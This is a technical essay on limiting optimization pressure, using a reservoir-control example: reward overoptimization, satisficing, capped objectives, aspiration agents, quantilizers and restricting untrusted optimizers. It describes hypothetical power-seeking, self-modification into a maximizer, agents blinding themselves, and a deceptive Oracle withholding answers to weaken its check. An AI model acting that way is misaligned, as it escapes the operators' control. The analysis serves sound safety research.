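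In the diabetes simulation, with rewards in thousands, the base policy scored −73 and optimizing the measured reward without a penalty scored −599. A KL penalty on actions also scored −73, so it prevented the damage but didn't improve on the base policy. Penalizing differences in both visited states and actions scored −49 with KL divergence and −48 with chi-squared divergence, so most of the improvement came from including states. Chi-squared divergence did clearly better than KL divergence in a small grid world but slightly worse in a pandemic simulation. These scores all use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which an operator without access to the true reward couldn't identify.

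### Experiments on pressure and damage

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, best-of-n sampling followed

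gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. By this formula the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. They fitted the curve to data up to n = 1,000 and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

The optimizer's curse does not explain why the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues note that independent, normally distributed errors would make it rise more slowly than the proxy score but never decline. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that the errors depended on the true value.

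Reinforcement learning followed a different curve and used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gain or damage. The same number of nats can therefore be too many for one method and harmless for another. Divergence also increases when wording changes without affecting any score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially while adding little divergence. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, but that figure is specific to those models and that method.

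The safe amount also depends on how much evidence went into the score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a score learned from M comparisons between pairs of options, where a fraction p of all options is relevant in any one situation. If true values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain from K nats of divergence is at most

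σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term in the minimum is the pressure, K, and the second is roughly the logarithm of the amount of data. Once K exceeds about ln(pM), more pressure can bring little benefit and may do harm. Each doubling of the data supports only about one more bit of pressure. If engineers compared 1,000 pairs of reservoir schedules and a tenth of all schedules were relevant in any given month, the budget would be about 4.6 nats, which is the pressure applied by choosing from the top 1 percent.

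Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the gains. This result is the most useful so far for setting a limit in advance, but it applies to learned scores, not to a fixed objective such as revenue, whose omissions do not shrink with more data.

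### When the damage begins

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) measure pressure by the fraction of options a selection keeps. They draw on recent theorems about what happens as that fraction approaches zero. If the true value has a heavier tail than the error, selection stays useful. As the error's tail gets heavier by comparison, selection becomes useless and then harmful, and in some cases the expected true value falls without limit. The theorems cover particular families of distributions.

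Maier and colleagues argue that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow in any of the many respects the objective leaves out. Since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, they call for a principled limit on optimization. Their argument supports having a limit but doesn't show where to set it, because we can't tell whether 5 bits is below an unknown breaking point.

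There is also a theorem on the benefits of limited pressure. Marklund and colleagues, whose bound on the information in a safe objective assumed a highly capable agent, also consider a weaker one. It chooses a distribution P over policies to maximize

λ × (expected measured reward) − D(P‖P₀),

where P₀ is a uniform choice among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. The number λ sets the pressure. However few bits the designer can communicate, some objective and some positive λ give a better expected result than P₀, provided that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in true value. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". It doesn't show how to find that objective or λ, or how large the benefit is.

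For a small λ, the true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between measured and true reward under P₀. A little pressure therefore helps if the two rewards are positively correlated among ordinary policies, and does harm from the start if they are negatively correlated.

Wahi's toy example contains both cases. A system can produce five outputs, and two proxies score them differently:

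| Output | Base probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base distribution has an average true value of 0.31. Proxy A scores common outputs almost correctly but overrates the two rarest. Its correlation with the true value under the base distribution is 0.93. Best-of-n sampling with this proxy raises the average true value to 0.68 at n = 8, but the average falls to 0.29 at n = 100 and approaches 0.10 as n grows further and output e is selected almost every time. *Correlated Proxies* gives a sensible warning here, since it guarantees an improvement at n = 8 but not at n = 100.

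Proxy B overrates the most common output, which is worthless. Picking whichever of just two samples proxy B scores higher lowers the average true value to 0.18. Only zero optimization pressure would prevent this harm, but the harm is much easier to detect than the one from proxy A. Engineers could rate a sample of ordinary outputs and find that proxy B's correlation with the true value is −0.43. The same test would make proxy A look excellent, because its errors affect only 4 percent of ordinary outputs.

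### Choosing the base distribution

To set a limit, engineers need a measure that bounds how likely the worst outcomes can become. KL divergence alone does not provide this bound, but the maximum ratio of an outcome's probability under optimization to its probability under the base distribution does. The guarantee for quantilizers, which sample from the top fraction of a base distribution, relies on this ratio. The measure must also cover the whole process that leads to an action, including the verifier, and it must describe behavior, because limiting the size of a change to a system is not enough. Wahi reports that one edit to a prompt raised a judge model's pass rate from 23 to 80 percent by imitating the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system became no better at identifying defects.

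Even a good measure of optimization pressure is relative to a base distribution. If every possible schedule is equally likely, selecting a particular one takes about 260 bits. If the engineers would have chosen that schedule once in a billion months, it takes about 30 bits. If the base distribution comes from last year's records and the controller already ran the dam last year, it may take none. An operator who sets a limit of 5 bits a year and updates the base distribution every year could therefore let up to 50 bits accumulate over a decade without ever exceeding the limit.

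The base distribution must also be safe in the respects that the specification omits. A ratio of 100 is acceptable if ordinary schedules cause one drowning per million months, but not if they cause one per thousand.

Developers often use a model trained to imitate people as the base, since nobody can write down the probabilities of human actions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to an imitator does not mean staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose engineers would never open all the gates at once, but the imitator gives this a probability of 0.1 percent because its data can't rule it out. A controller that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the engineers.

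The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives more weight to patterns of behavior that a short program can describe. One such pattern is to act like the engineers until something happens for the first time, and then maximize revenue by any means. No past record contradicts this pattern, so the imitator must give it some probability. A controller can therefore adopt it with a KL divergence from the imitator of roughly the length, in bits, of a program that describes the objective, the event and the level of reward to reach. More training data raises this divergence extremely slowly, because events that are simple to describe keep happening for the first time. The theorem they prove concerns an idealized imitator, but when they trained a language model with a KL penalty, they found bad, though not catastrophic, behavior of the kind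 it predicts.

Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to the same event, is a worse constraint than KL divergence. A limit of 0.01 lets a policy do anything 1 percent of the time, even if the base policy imitates the engineers perfectly. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what a person would do, but their version requires too much computation to run.

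The reservoir's operator could draw directly on past schedules instead of imitating them. Twenty years of records contain 240 monthly schedules, so always choosing the highest-earning one applies at most about 8 bits of optimization. But the records cover only the conditions of those years, and a schedule that was safe in an ordinary spring may not be safe in a record snowmelt.

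## Satisficing and capped objectives

An operator who always picks the highest-earning of 240 past schedules is still maximizing revenue within that list. The operator could instead decide how much revenue is enough and accept any verified schedule that earns at least that much. The economist Herbert Simon called this approach satisficing.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) describes a house seller who treats $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as very satisfactory. The seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. Simon calls the threshold an aspiration level and suggests that it rises when people easily find satisfactory options and falls when they don't.

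Simon was mainly concerned with how much computation a decision requires. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes two ways to make a hard decision manageable. One can find the best option in a simplified model, or a good enough option in a more realistic one. Satisficing might therefore let engineers add oxygen or gate speed to a reservoir model, even if the resulting model would be too slow to optimize.

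### Which schedule a threshold selects

Suppose the highest-earning verified schedule earns $6.3 million and the cautious engineer's schedule earns $291,000 less. If the operator asks for at least $6 million, both qualify, and so do a great many others.

The threshold does not determine which of the satisfactory schedules the dam will use. Simon acknowledged this and proposed that the chooser takes the first satisfactory option found. A chess player who finds a forced mate plays it without checking for another, so nobody can predict the move without knowing the order of the search. If the operator's software starts with the engineers' past schedules, it will probably return an ordinary one. If it runs a standard solver and then checks that the result earns at least $6 million, it will return the highest-earning schedule, which passes the test whenever any schedule does.

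Satisficing weakens the argument that an optimizer will cause permitted harm, because that argument requires the harmful schedule to score higher than every harmless one. A satisficer accepts any schedule that meets its threshold. Avoiding the surge past the campsite costs only $50,000, so schedules that protect the campers also meet the threshold, but the objective doesn't favor them over the harmful one.

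A threshold can also allow harms that maximizing would prevent. The revenue-maximizing controller never wastes water through the spillway. Each m³/s spilled for a day loses $1,000 in revenue, so a satisficer with $300,000 to spare could spill 300 m³/s all day and still earn $6 million.

The range of acceptable schedules also depends on conditions. In a dry month, the best verified schedule might earn only $6.01 million, and the same threshold would then allow few schedules except those close to the maximum. An aspiration level that falls in hard times, as Simon described, would avoid this.

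### Armstrong's argument

A more capable satisficer might have a reason to start maximizing. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that stops once its expected utility reaches a target. If utility is the number of paperclips and the target is 9, the agent can stop when it is 90 percent sure of having made ten. Armstrong's argument rests on the inequality

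E[U | an agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U | an agent satisfices U].

Unlike a maximizer, a satisficer doesn't always make the decision with the highest expected utility. A satisficer that can rewrite itself could therefore reach its target by becoming a maximizer and then working out the details. If the original task is complicated and the rewriting is simple, this may be the easiest satisfactory plan to find. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless some very well-designed rule prevents such plans.

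The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is an acceptable plan whenever satisficing is, but not that the agent will choose it, which also depends on the order in which it searches plans. The argument assumes that the agent can modify itself or build other agents, and that nobody penalizes it for being a maximizer. The reservoir controller can only output 30 releases, so it cannot modify itself or build other agents, but an agent that writes and runs software might be able to.

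In a comment on the post, a reader gives an example where a satisficer needs to become a maximizer. Sally has a target of 9 paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss her expected result is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the 9, so her expected result is (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it. She therefore has to change before the game begins.

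Another reader points out that Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself if she can choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it. But she would choose the maximizer's strategy, so Armstrong takes this as further support for his argument. The example depends on a demanding target, since no strategy can average more than 9. With a target of 8.5 or less, Sally could remain a satisficer.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from two definitions of a satisficer. For a target of c, the agent could maximize either

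min(E[U], c) or E[min(U, c)].

The first formula caps the average, and the second caps the value of each outcome before averaging. Suppose a reservoir schedule has an even chance of earning $12 million or nothing, and the cap is $6 million. The schedule earns $6 million on average, so it gets the maximum score under the first formula. Under the second it scores only $3 million, so the controller would prefer a schedule that reliably earns $6 million.

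The second formula avoids such gambles, but it describes an ordinary maximizer with a bounded utility function. Unless the agent is certain of success, it can always gain by becoming a little more certain. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that obsessively counts the paperclips it has already made.

### Specifications that can be fully satisfied

Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, in order to relieve optimization pressure. They therefore exclude unbounded evaluations of the world, such as a reward for every additional dollar or every additional life saved, but allow bounded reward functions.

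A utility function can be bounded and still be impossible to satisfy completely. A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post mentions n/(n + 1), where n is the number of paperclips. Its value never exceeds 1, but another paperclip always increases it. To relieve the pressure to make more, a utility function must reach its maximum at a level the system can attain, as min(n, 9) does.

A yes-or-no goal meets this condition if success is certain, which it rarely is. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple warns that an agent in an uncertain world can always make success more likely by gaining power. Suppose the controller's goal is to earn at least $6 million, and it can also act outside the dam. An ordinary schedule succeeds with probability 98.5 percent. Taking control of an upstream dam would raise this to 99.5 percent, and also controlling the regional electricity market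 would raise it to 99.9 percent. An agent that maximizes the probability of success would do both.

Dalrymple therefore proposes capping the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98 percent:

score = min(P(success), 0.98).

All three plans now score 0.98, so the agent gains nothing from the takeovers. It also loses nothing, so he adds the penalty for divergence, which breaks the tie in favor of the ordinary schedule if engineers have defined divergence well. But the agent will search as hard as it can for the plan with the lowest penalty, so part of the optimization pressure moves to that definition.

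A cap is better suited to the task objective than to safety. A system that gets the maximum score for a 98 percent chance of avoiding a flood in a given month has no reason to reduce the risk below 2 percent. Over 12 independent months, the chance of at least one flood would be 21.5 percent. The design would need to keep the reservoir's separate limit of 0.1 percent and apply the 98 percent cap only to revenue.

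### When the agent is unsure it has reached the cap

Uncertainty about the outcome doesn't defeat the cap, because P(success) already includes it. The harder case is an agent that is unsure of the probability itself. Suppose it gives 80 percent credence to a model in which its plan succeeds 99 percent of the time, and 20 percent to a model in which the figure is 90 percent. The average is 97.2 percent, so it has a reason to improve the plan. What happens next depends on where engineers put the cap:

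- If they cap the average, the agent can stop once the plan's chance of success in the pessimistic model reaches 94 percent, because the average is then 98 percent.
- If they cap the probability within each model and then average, the agent gains until the plan reaches 98 percent in both models. With thousands of models, it would have a reason to prepare for even the least likely ones.

Capping the average is therefore better here. It does not encourage the gambles it allowed with revenue, because a yes-or-no goal has no enormous payoff to offset a high chance of failure.

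A worst-case model, such as the one Dalrymple wants for human behavior, makes the cap harder to reach. An ordinary schedule might actually succeed 99 percent of the time but have a proven probability of only 95 percent, because under the model the farm can take water whenever the river is low enough. The controller could raise the proven probability by holding the river so high that the farm can never open its intake. Until it reaches the cap, the controller has the same incentive to control its surroundings as an agent with no cap. Engineers could reduce this problem by calculating the proven probability for their own ordinary schedules and setting the cap no higher than that.

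The timing of the calculation also matters. If an agent must keep its estimated probability above 98 percent while it acts, bad news can push the estimate below that threshold and make the agent seek more control again. Participants in the discussion of Armstrong's post foresee a worse response, in which the agent blinds itself or switches itself off so that no new information can lower its estimate. A reservoir controller, for example, could ignore its level gauge. Scoring a complete plan once, before it runs, removes this incentive, but the plan must then specify what to do if things go wrong.

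### Aiming for a range

Another approach sets an upper limit as well as a lower one. SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents whose goals are constraints, called aspirations. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) presents an algorithm for such an agent. The user chooses some quantities to measure and a convex set of acceptable values for their expected totals. For example, a shopper might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than €1 each.

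A target range with an upper limit partly answers Armstrong's objection. If the expected number of paperclips must be between 8 and 11, an agent that turned into a paperclip maximizer would overshoot and fail. One of Armstrong's readers proposed this goal, and he replied that such an agent is still maximizing a bounded utility function. That is true if the agent maximizes its chance of being in the range. The algorithm of Dima and colleagues instead constructs a policy that meets the target and leaves other choices open.

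With a single quantity, such as revenue, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Before starting, the agent uses the world model to calculate the lowest and highest expected revenue it could still earn from each state and after each action.
2. In each state, it picks a candidate action by any method the designers like.
3. It gives the action its own target range, by moving the current range as little as necessary to fit what is achievable after that action and shrinking it if it is too wide.
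4. If the new range is too high or too low, the agent picks a second action that errs in the other direction. It then chooses randomly between the two, with probabilities that keep the average within the current range.
5. After seeing the result, it calculates a target range for the new state and repeats the process.

Suppose the controller needs to earn $200,000 on the last day. Its first candidate is to release 400 m³/s, which would earn $400,000. It could balance this with a release of 50 m³/s, which would earn $50,000. If it chooses the larger release with probability 3/7 and the smaller one otherwise, it earns $200,000 on average.

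With d quantities, the achievable totals form a complicated shape. The algorithm replaces it with a simpler shape, such as a triangle for two quantities, whose corners are the results of d + 1 reference policies. Some set of deterministic reference policies will work for any achievable goal.

The agent is guaranteed to meet its target on average if the world model is correct, the target is achievable and the reference policies suit it. The proof works backwards from the end. If the agent can meet any target it might receive tomorrow, it can also meet today's, because today's choice probabilities and tomorrow's targets together keep the expected total within today's range. The proof also assumes that the agent fully observes the state and that no state recurs, which is ensured by including the date in the state.

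Dima and colleagues note that the quantities can be probabilities of events. The reservoir's operator could require a flood probability between 0 and 0.001 and at least a 90 percent chance of earning $6 million. Their algorithm would then provide the kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues want, without an objective that pushes the flood risk up to its limit.

### Choosing among the policies that qualify

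A guarantee about averages permits some alarming policies. If the lowest-earning schedule brings in $1.5 million and the highest-earning one $6.3 million, a controller can average $6 million by following the highest-earning schedule 94 percent of the time and the lowest-earning one otherwise. This policy meets a $6 million target but is hardly milder than maximizing.

Safety therefore depends on how the agent picks its candidate actions. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria:

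- Low variance: the agent prefers actions that keep the actual total close to its average, which discourages the random choice between extreme schedules.
- Low disordering potential: it avoids states from which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether through a fault or on purpose. The measure is the largest entropy (a measure of unpredictability) that any policy could give to the sequence of future states.
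- Closeness to a default policy: it prefers actions that keep its KL divergence from a policy such as one learned from human operators low.

If nothing in the environment is random, disordering potential is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about. A reservoir with plenty of water allows more sequences of releases than a nearly empty one, so this criterion favors a lower level. That may protect the town but could leave the farm and the fish short of water. The default policy would discourage a sudden surge if engineers almost never cause one. The variance and entropy calculations do not account for a loss of oxygen that the model omits.

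Strictly minimizing any of these measures would create a new objective for the agent to exploit. Dima and colleagues instead combine them into a penalty g(a) and choose action a with probability proportional to e^(−βg(a)). The choice is fairly random when β is small and approaches strict minimization as β grows.

The agent can also start as a satisficer, with a target range from a threshold up to the highest achievable total. As the range moves and shrinks from step to step, its upper end may fall below the maximum still achievable. The agent then avoids maximizing in some situations where an ordinary satisficer might maximize.

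### Experiments with aspirations

The published tests mostly concern the amount of computation required. Dima and colleagues ran their search for reference policies in randomly generated environments with two actions and two possible next states at each step. The number of policies the search had to try grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities, though they could not prove that it always would. Once the agent has its reference policies, the computation per step does not depend on the number of states. They also report that early experiments with reinforcement learning, using one quantity, suggest that agents can learn the reference values instead of calculating them from a model. None of these tests measured whether the agents caused less harm than maximizers when the specification left something out.

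*Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) describes a separate method, RS², which makes learning more efficient by comparing the agent's expected return with an aspiration level and adjusting how widely it explores. The paper recommends such methods for power control and inventory management, where keeping supply above a threshold matters most. A reservoir operator with a fixed delivery contract has a similar need. However, an agent that reaches its target quickly may still do so in a harmful way.

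## Random selection among verified options

When many schedules are acceptable, the operator could choose among them at random. Random selection does not favor schedules that exploit gaps in the specification, but it is only as safe as the schedules available.

### Uniform choice

The simplest rule gives every verified schedule the same probability. With 30 daily releases, each a whole number from 0 to 400 m³/s, there are about 10⁷⁸ possible schedules. If the level limit excludes few of them, choosing one uniformly is almost the same as choosing each day's release independently. The release then rises by more than 150 m³/s overnight five or six times a month on average, and only about one schedule in 5,000 has no such rise. Uniform choice earns less than the revenue-maximizing controller because it ignores prices, and it endangers the campers nearly every month rather than when prices jump.

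The schedules that people use are a tiny and unusual part of the verified set. Operators keep the river fairly steady for reasons that nobody wrote into the specification, and a uniform random choice takes none of them into account.

The result of a uniform random choice also depends on how engineers describe the options. If the software chooses from a list of all 10⁷⁸ schedules, it will almost certainly never pick one that keeps the same release all month, because only 401 do. If it first chooses between a steady and a varying release and then fills in the details, it picks a steady schedule half the time. Both procedures give equal chances to the items on their lists, and nothing in the specification favors one list over the other.

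### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed starting from a base distribution that reflects what people do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result, the quantilizer, as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It works as follows:

1. Take a base distribution, such as the 240 monthly schedules in the dam's records, each equally likely.
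2. Rank the options by the objective.
3. Keep the top fraction q. With q = 0.05, that leaves the 12 schedules that earned the most.
4. Choose one of these at random, keeping their relative probabilities from the base distribution.

With q = 1, this copies past operators. As q approaches zero, it approaches always choosing the highest-earning schedule in the records.

Let β(a) be the probability of option a under the base distribution and π(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The options that remain had a total probability of q, so rescaling them to sum to 1 multiplies each by 1/q. The others drop to zero. Therefore π(a) ≤ β(a)/q for every option. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

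E_π[c] = Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ β(a)c(a) = E_β[c]/q.

A 0.05-quantilizer therefore causes at most 20 times as much expected harm as the base distribution. This bound holds even when c is unknown, so it covers fish that die from a lack of oxygen even if no model of the reservoir includes oxygen.

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same cost guarantee does better on the objective. If a method guarantees at most 1/q times the base distribution's cost, whatever the cost turns out to be, it cannot choose any option a with probability above β(a)/q, because that option might carry the entire cost. The most it can do for the objective is raise the best options to this ceiling until their probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

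Engineers could also discard the top 1 percent of the ranking, where the strangest options are likely to be. Keeping only the options between the 95th and 99th percentiles raises the factor from 20 to 25, because fewer options share the probability, so the general bound gets slightly worse. Trimming helps only if engineers have reason to believe that most of the harm lies in the top 1 percent.

### Adding a verifier

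A proof gives a strong guarantee about the harms the specification covers, while the quantilizer gives a weaker guarantee about all harms, including those involving variables the specification omits. An operator can get both guarantees by discarding every schedule that fails verification and quantilizing the rest.

The bound for this combination is a derivation from Taylor's result. Let P(S) be the probability that a schedule from the base distribution belongs to the verified set S. Filtering multiplies the probability of each verified schedule by 1/P(S), and quantilizing multiplies it by at most 1/q again. The expected cost is therefore at most

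E_β[c] / (q · P(S)).

Suppose past operators' schedules caused an average of $2,000 a month in damage that the model leaves out, and half of those schedules pass verification. With q = 0.05, the factor is 1/(0.05 × 0.5) = 40, so the expected damage is at most $80,000 a month. 120 of the recorded schedules pass, and the controller picks one of the top six at random, which makes each of the six 40 times as likely to be used as it was under the past operators.

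This is a worst case, in which those six schedules caused all the damage in the records. If damage is unrelated to revenue or verification, the average stays at $2,000. Engineers can tighten the bound by measuring damage among the verified schedules alone. If these caused $1,500 a month on average, the bound would be 20 × $1,500, or $30,000.

The order of the steps matters because a schedule can earn more by overfilling the reservoir, so an operator who took the top 5 percent first might find that none of them pass verification. If ordinary schedules rarely pass, P(S) is too small for the bound to be useful.

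### Choosing afresh every day

The bound applies to a single choice. If a controller quantilizes separately at each of T steps, each choice can multiply the probability of a sequence by up to 1/q, and all T choices together can multiply it by up to (1/q)ᵀ. With one choice a day for 30 days and q = 0.05, that is about 10³⁹.

Suppose the operators release more than 200 m³/s on half of all days, independently from day to day, and these large releases earn more. A controller that picks at random from the top-earning half of the operators' releases each day makes 30 large releases in a row and may drain the reservoir. The operators would do this about once in a billion months. A controller that picks at random from the top-earning half of their monthly schedules would do it at most twice as often as the operators.

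If each day's damage depended only on that day's release, daily choices would still raise the total by a factor of at most 1/q. Damage that builds up, such as bank erosion, violates this assumption. It is safer to sample one complete policy for the whole period over which harm can accumulate, because sampling a new schedule every month does not bound the harm from a year of erosion.

Quantilal control, a method by Vanessa Kosoy, avoids sampling from a list. It applies to a Markov decision process and assumes a hidden penalty that depends on the state. All that engineers know about this penalty is that it averages at most η under the base policy. Let d_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later days discounted. The method finds the policy that maximizes

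E_π[r] − η · max over s of [d_π(s)/d_β(s)],

where r is the reward. The subtracted term is the worst that the hidden penalty could do, which happens when all of it lies in the state whose frequency has risen most. In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy (2018) shows that an algorithm can solve this exactly in polynomial time, so planning this way is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

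The guarantee requires that the penalty depend on states the model can distinguish. If a bank collapses after 300 sharp rises, the state must include a count of those rises. Quantilal control therefore depends more on what the model contains than the original quantilizer does.

### Disasters in the base distribution

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantilizer to someone who picks an apple at random from a large heap containing one rotten apple. The chosen apple is very likely safe, even though nobody inspected it. But a quantilizer can multiply the probability of a disaster relative to the base distribution, so it is safe only if disasters are very rare in that distribution.

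Random choice also doesn't help when the options that score best on the objective are all harmful. If every schedule in the top 5 percent strands fish, the controller strands fish every month, and the bound still holds because operators must have stranded fish in at least 5 percent of months. A larger q would let in harmless schedules along with mediocre ones. Nobody can tell from revenue alone whether the top schedules are all harmful. *Embedded Agency* describes the resulting temptation to lower q, which appears to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

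Choosing at random among options within, say, 1 percent of the maximum revenue would avoid mediocre results but lose the guarantee. If only one past schedule in 100,000 earned that much, the factor would be 100,000.

Ordinary actions may also have large hidden effects that cancel out. Suppose half of all schedules do $1 million of unmodeled damage and the other half bring $1 million of unmodeled benefit. The operators do no net harm on average, but a quantilizer might pick only from the damaging half. The bound would not prevent this, because it allows up to 20 times the average damage before subtracting benefits, which is $500,000 here. MIRI lists such cases among the known weaknesses of quantilizers.

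A quantilizer is less prone than a satisficer to the problem Armstrong raised, that the agent might turn into a maximizer. Handing control to a maximizer is a good way to reach a revenue target, but people rarely do it, so the base distribution gives it little probability. If operators would hand the dam to an untested optimizer once in 10,000 months, a 0.05-quantilizer would do so at most once in 500 months. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer still has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too.

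### When quantilizing beats imitating and maximizing

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out which strategy gives the best guarantee. True performance is U + I, where U is the stated objective and I is everything it leaves out. The designer knows only that I averages at least −k under the base distribution. The best strategy depends on how high or low the value of I can be for a single option.

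If hidden effects can be arbitrarily bad but never better than some limit c, the best guarantee comes from a quantilizer, which achieves at least

E_π[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

Taylor's original case is c = 0, where the objective never underrates an option. Allowing for hidden benefits (c > 0) weakens the guarantee considerably. With q = 0.05, setting c to $10,000 lowers the guarantee by $190,000.

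The best q depends on how much revenue rises towards the top of the ranking. Suppose hidden effects are only ever harmful, and verified schedules earn $5.5 million on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of $200,000. The combined bound then gives these guarantees, in thousands of dollars a month:

| q | Average revenue | Largest expected damage | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
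| 1 | 5,500 | 4 | 5,496 |
| 0.5 | 5,660 | 8 | 5,652 |
| 0.05 | 5,913 | 80 | 5,833 |
| 0.01 | 6,033 | 400 | 5,633 |

A q of about 0.05 is close to the best choice here. If the hidden damage were worse or revenue varied less, a larger q would be better, and in some cases the operator should simply imitate.

The ranking of strategies changes if hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not. Either maximizing or imitating then does at least as well as random selection. For example, if no schedule could do more than $100,000 of hidden damage, the $6.3 million schedule would guarantee $6.2 million, more than any entry in the table.

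If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitating past behavior has any guarantee. Past dam operators may have occasionally made a large release that cleared silt from the riverbed, and a quantilizer might never choose one. Since nobody knows which ordinary habits have such benefits, any departure from them could be arbitrarily harmful. This probably describes a general-purpose AI system acting in the open world. A dam on a well-studied river is closer to Taylor's case, though it may not fit exactly because of effects like the silt clearing.

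Carey also shows that many methods mixing imitation with optimization have no lower bound on performance. If a method adds a bonus for human-like behavior to the objective and then picks the single best option, that option may carry all the hidden damage.

The experiments used three simulated tasks, each with a misleading objective and a set of recorded human attempts:

- In Mountain Car, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill.
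- In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to move forward but earned reward for leaning forward. The maximizer leaned and fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely.

Quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three tasks. Compared with imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The abstract nevertheless says that they outperformed the baselines. Theory gave reason to expect an advantage only in pinball. Carey notes that the trained networks only approximated a quantilizer and learned from limited data, with 380 recorded games for pinball. Keeping only the top fraction leaves even less to learn from, which could cancel the benefit of better examples. The dam's operator would avoid the approximation by reusing recorded schedules directly.

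### Untrusted generators

The bound holds only if the options come from the base distribution and the final draw is random. If an untrusted AI system supplies the options, it could list a thousand trivial variations of one dangerous schedule, and a fair random draw would probably pick one of them.

The bound holds however the AI system ranks the options, even dishonestly, because the proof uses only the fact that each option's probability rises by at most a factor of 1/q. A similar argument covers a system that may pick any one of n trusted samples. The cost of its pick cannot exceed the total cost of all n, so its expected cost is at most n times that of the base distribution. If operators draw 20 past schedules at random and let an untrusted optimizer choose one, the same factor of 20 applies, even if the optimizer picks the worst.

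Choosing one of 20 samples conveys about 4.3 bits, so a 0.05-quantilizer leaves an optimizer roughly as much freedom as a 4.3-bit output would. Using those bits to select among ordinary human schedules is safer than using them to control the gates directly, because the base distribution determines what the selection can cause. Quantilizers therefore add something to the older idea of restricting an AI system's output, though some critics take the similar bit count as a sign that they don't.

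In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer (2024) uses trusted randomness to restrict the Oracle, a powerful optimizer that may have a hidden purpose. Suppose N outputs meet the user's requirements and d of these are dangerous. The user randomly selects a hash function that assigns each output a number from 1 to m, and accepts only outputs that meet the requirements and are numbered 1.

Each of the d dangerous outputs passes with probability 1/m, so the chance that any of them passes is at most d/m. On average, N/m of the N acceptable outputs remain, and the chance that none remains is below m/N if the hash values of any two outputs are independent. The method works when m is much larger than d and much smaller than N. With N = 10¹², d = 1,000 and m = 10⁷, about 100,000 acceptable outputs remain, and the chance that any dangerous output remains is at most one in 10,000. The Oracle can then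 search the remaining outputs without limit, because they probably include no dangerous ones.

As m approaches N, only about one acceptable output remains, and the method becomes a uniform random choice. It then has all the problems of uniform choice, unless the user weights the outputs to imitate a better base distribution. Fischer also concedes that it is unclear how to choose m in practice. If the Oracle returns nothing, the user may be tempted to lower m, so a deceptive Oracle could withhold answers until m is low enough to allow a dangerous one.

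The method assumes that dangerous outputs are rare, because a harmful plan must be highly optimized for its hidden purpose. A commenter disputes this by describing an Oracle that plans a cancer research project. The plan uses a database with a default password, and outsiders copy the Oracle from it, though no step in the plan was malicious. Far more plans are insecure than secure, so a random plan is probably insecure. Fischer replies that ordinary security measures can deal with accidents, and that removing a superintelligent adversary is still valuable. This is reasonable, but the specification alone must rule out harms that are common among permitted options, such as surges in random schedules.

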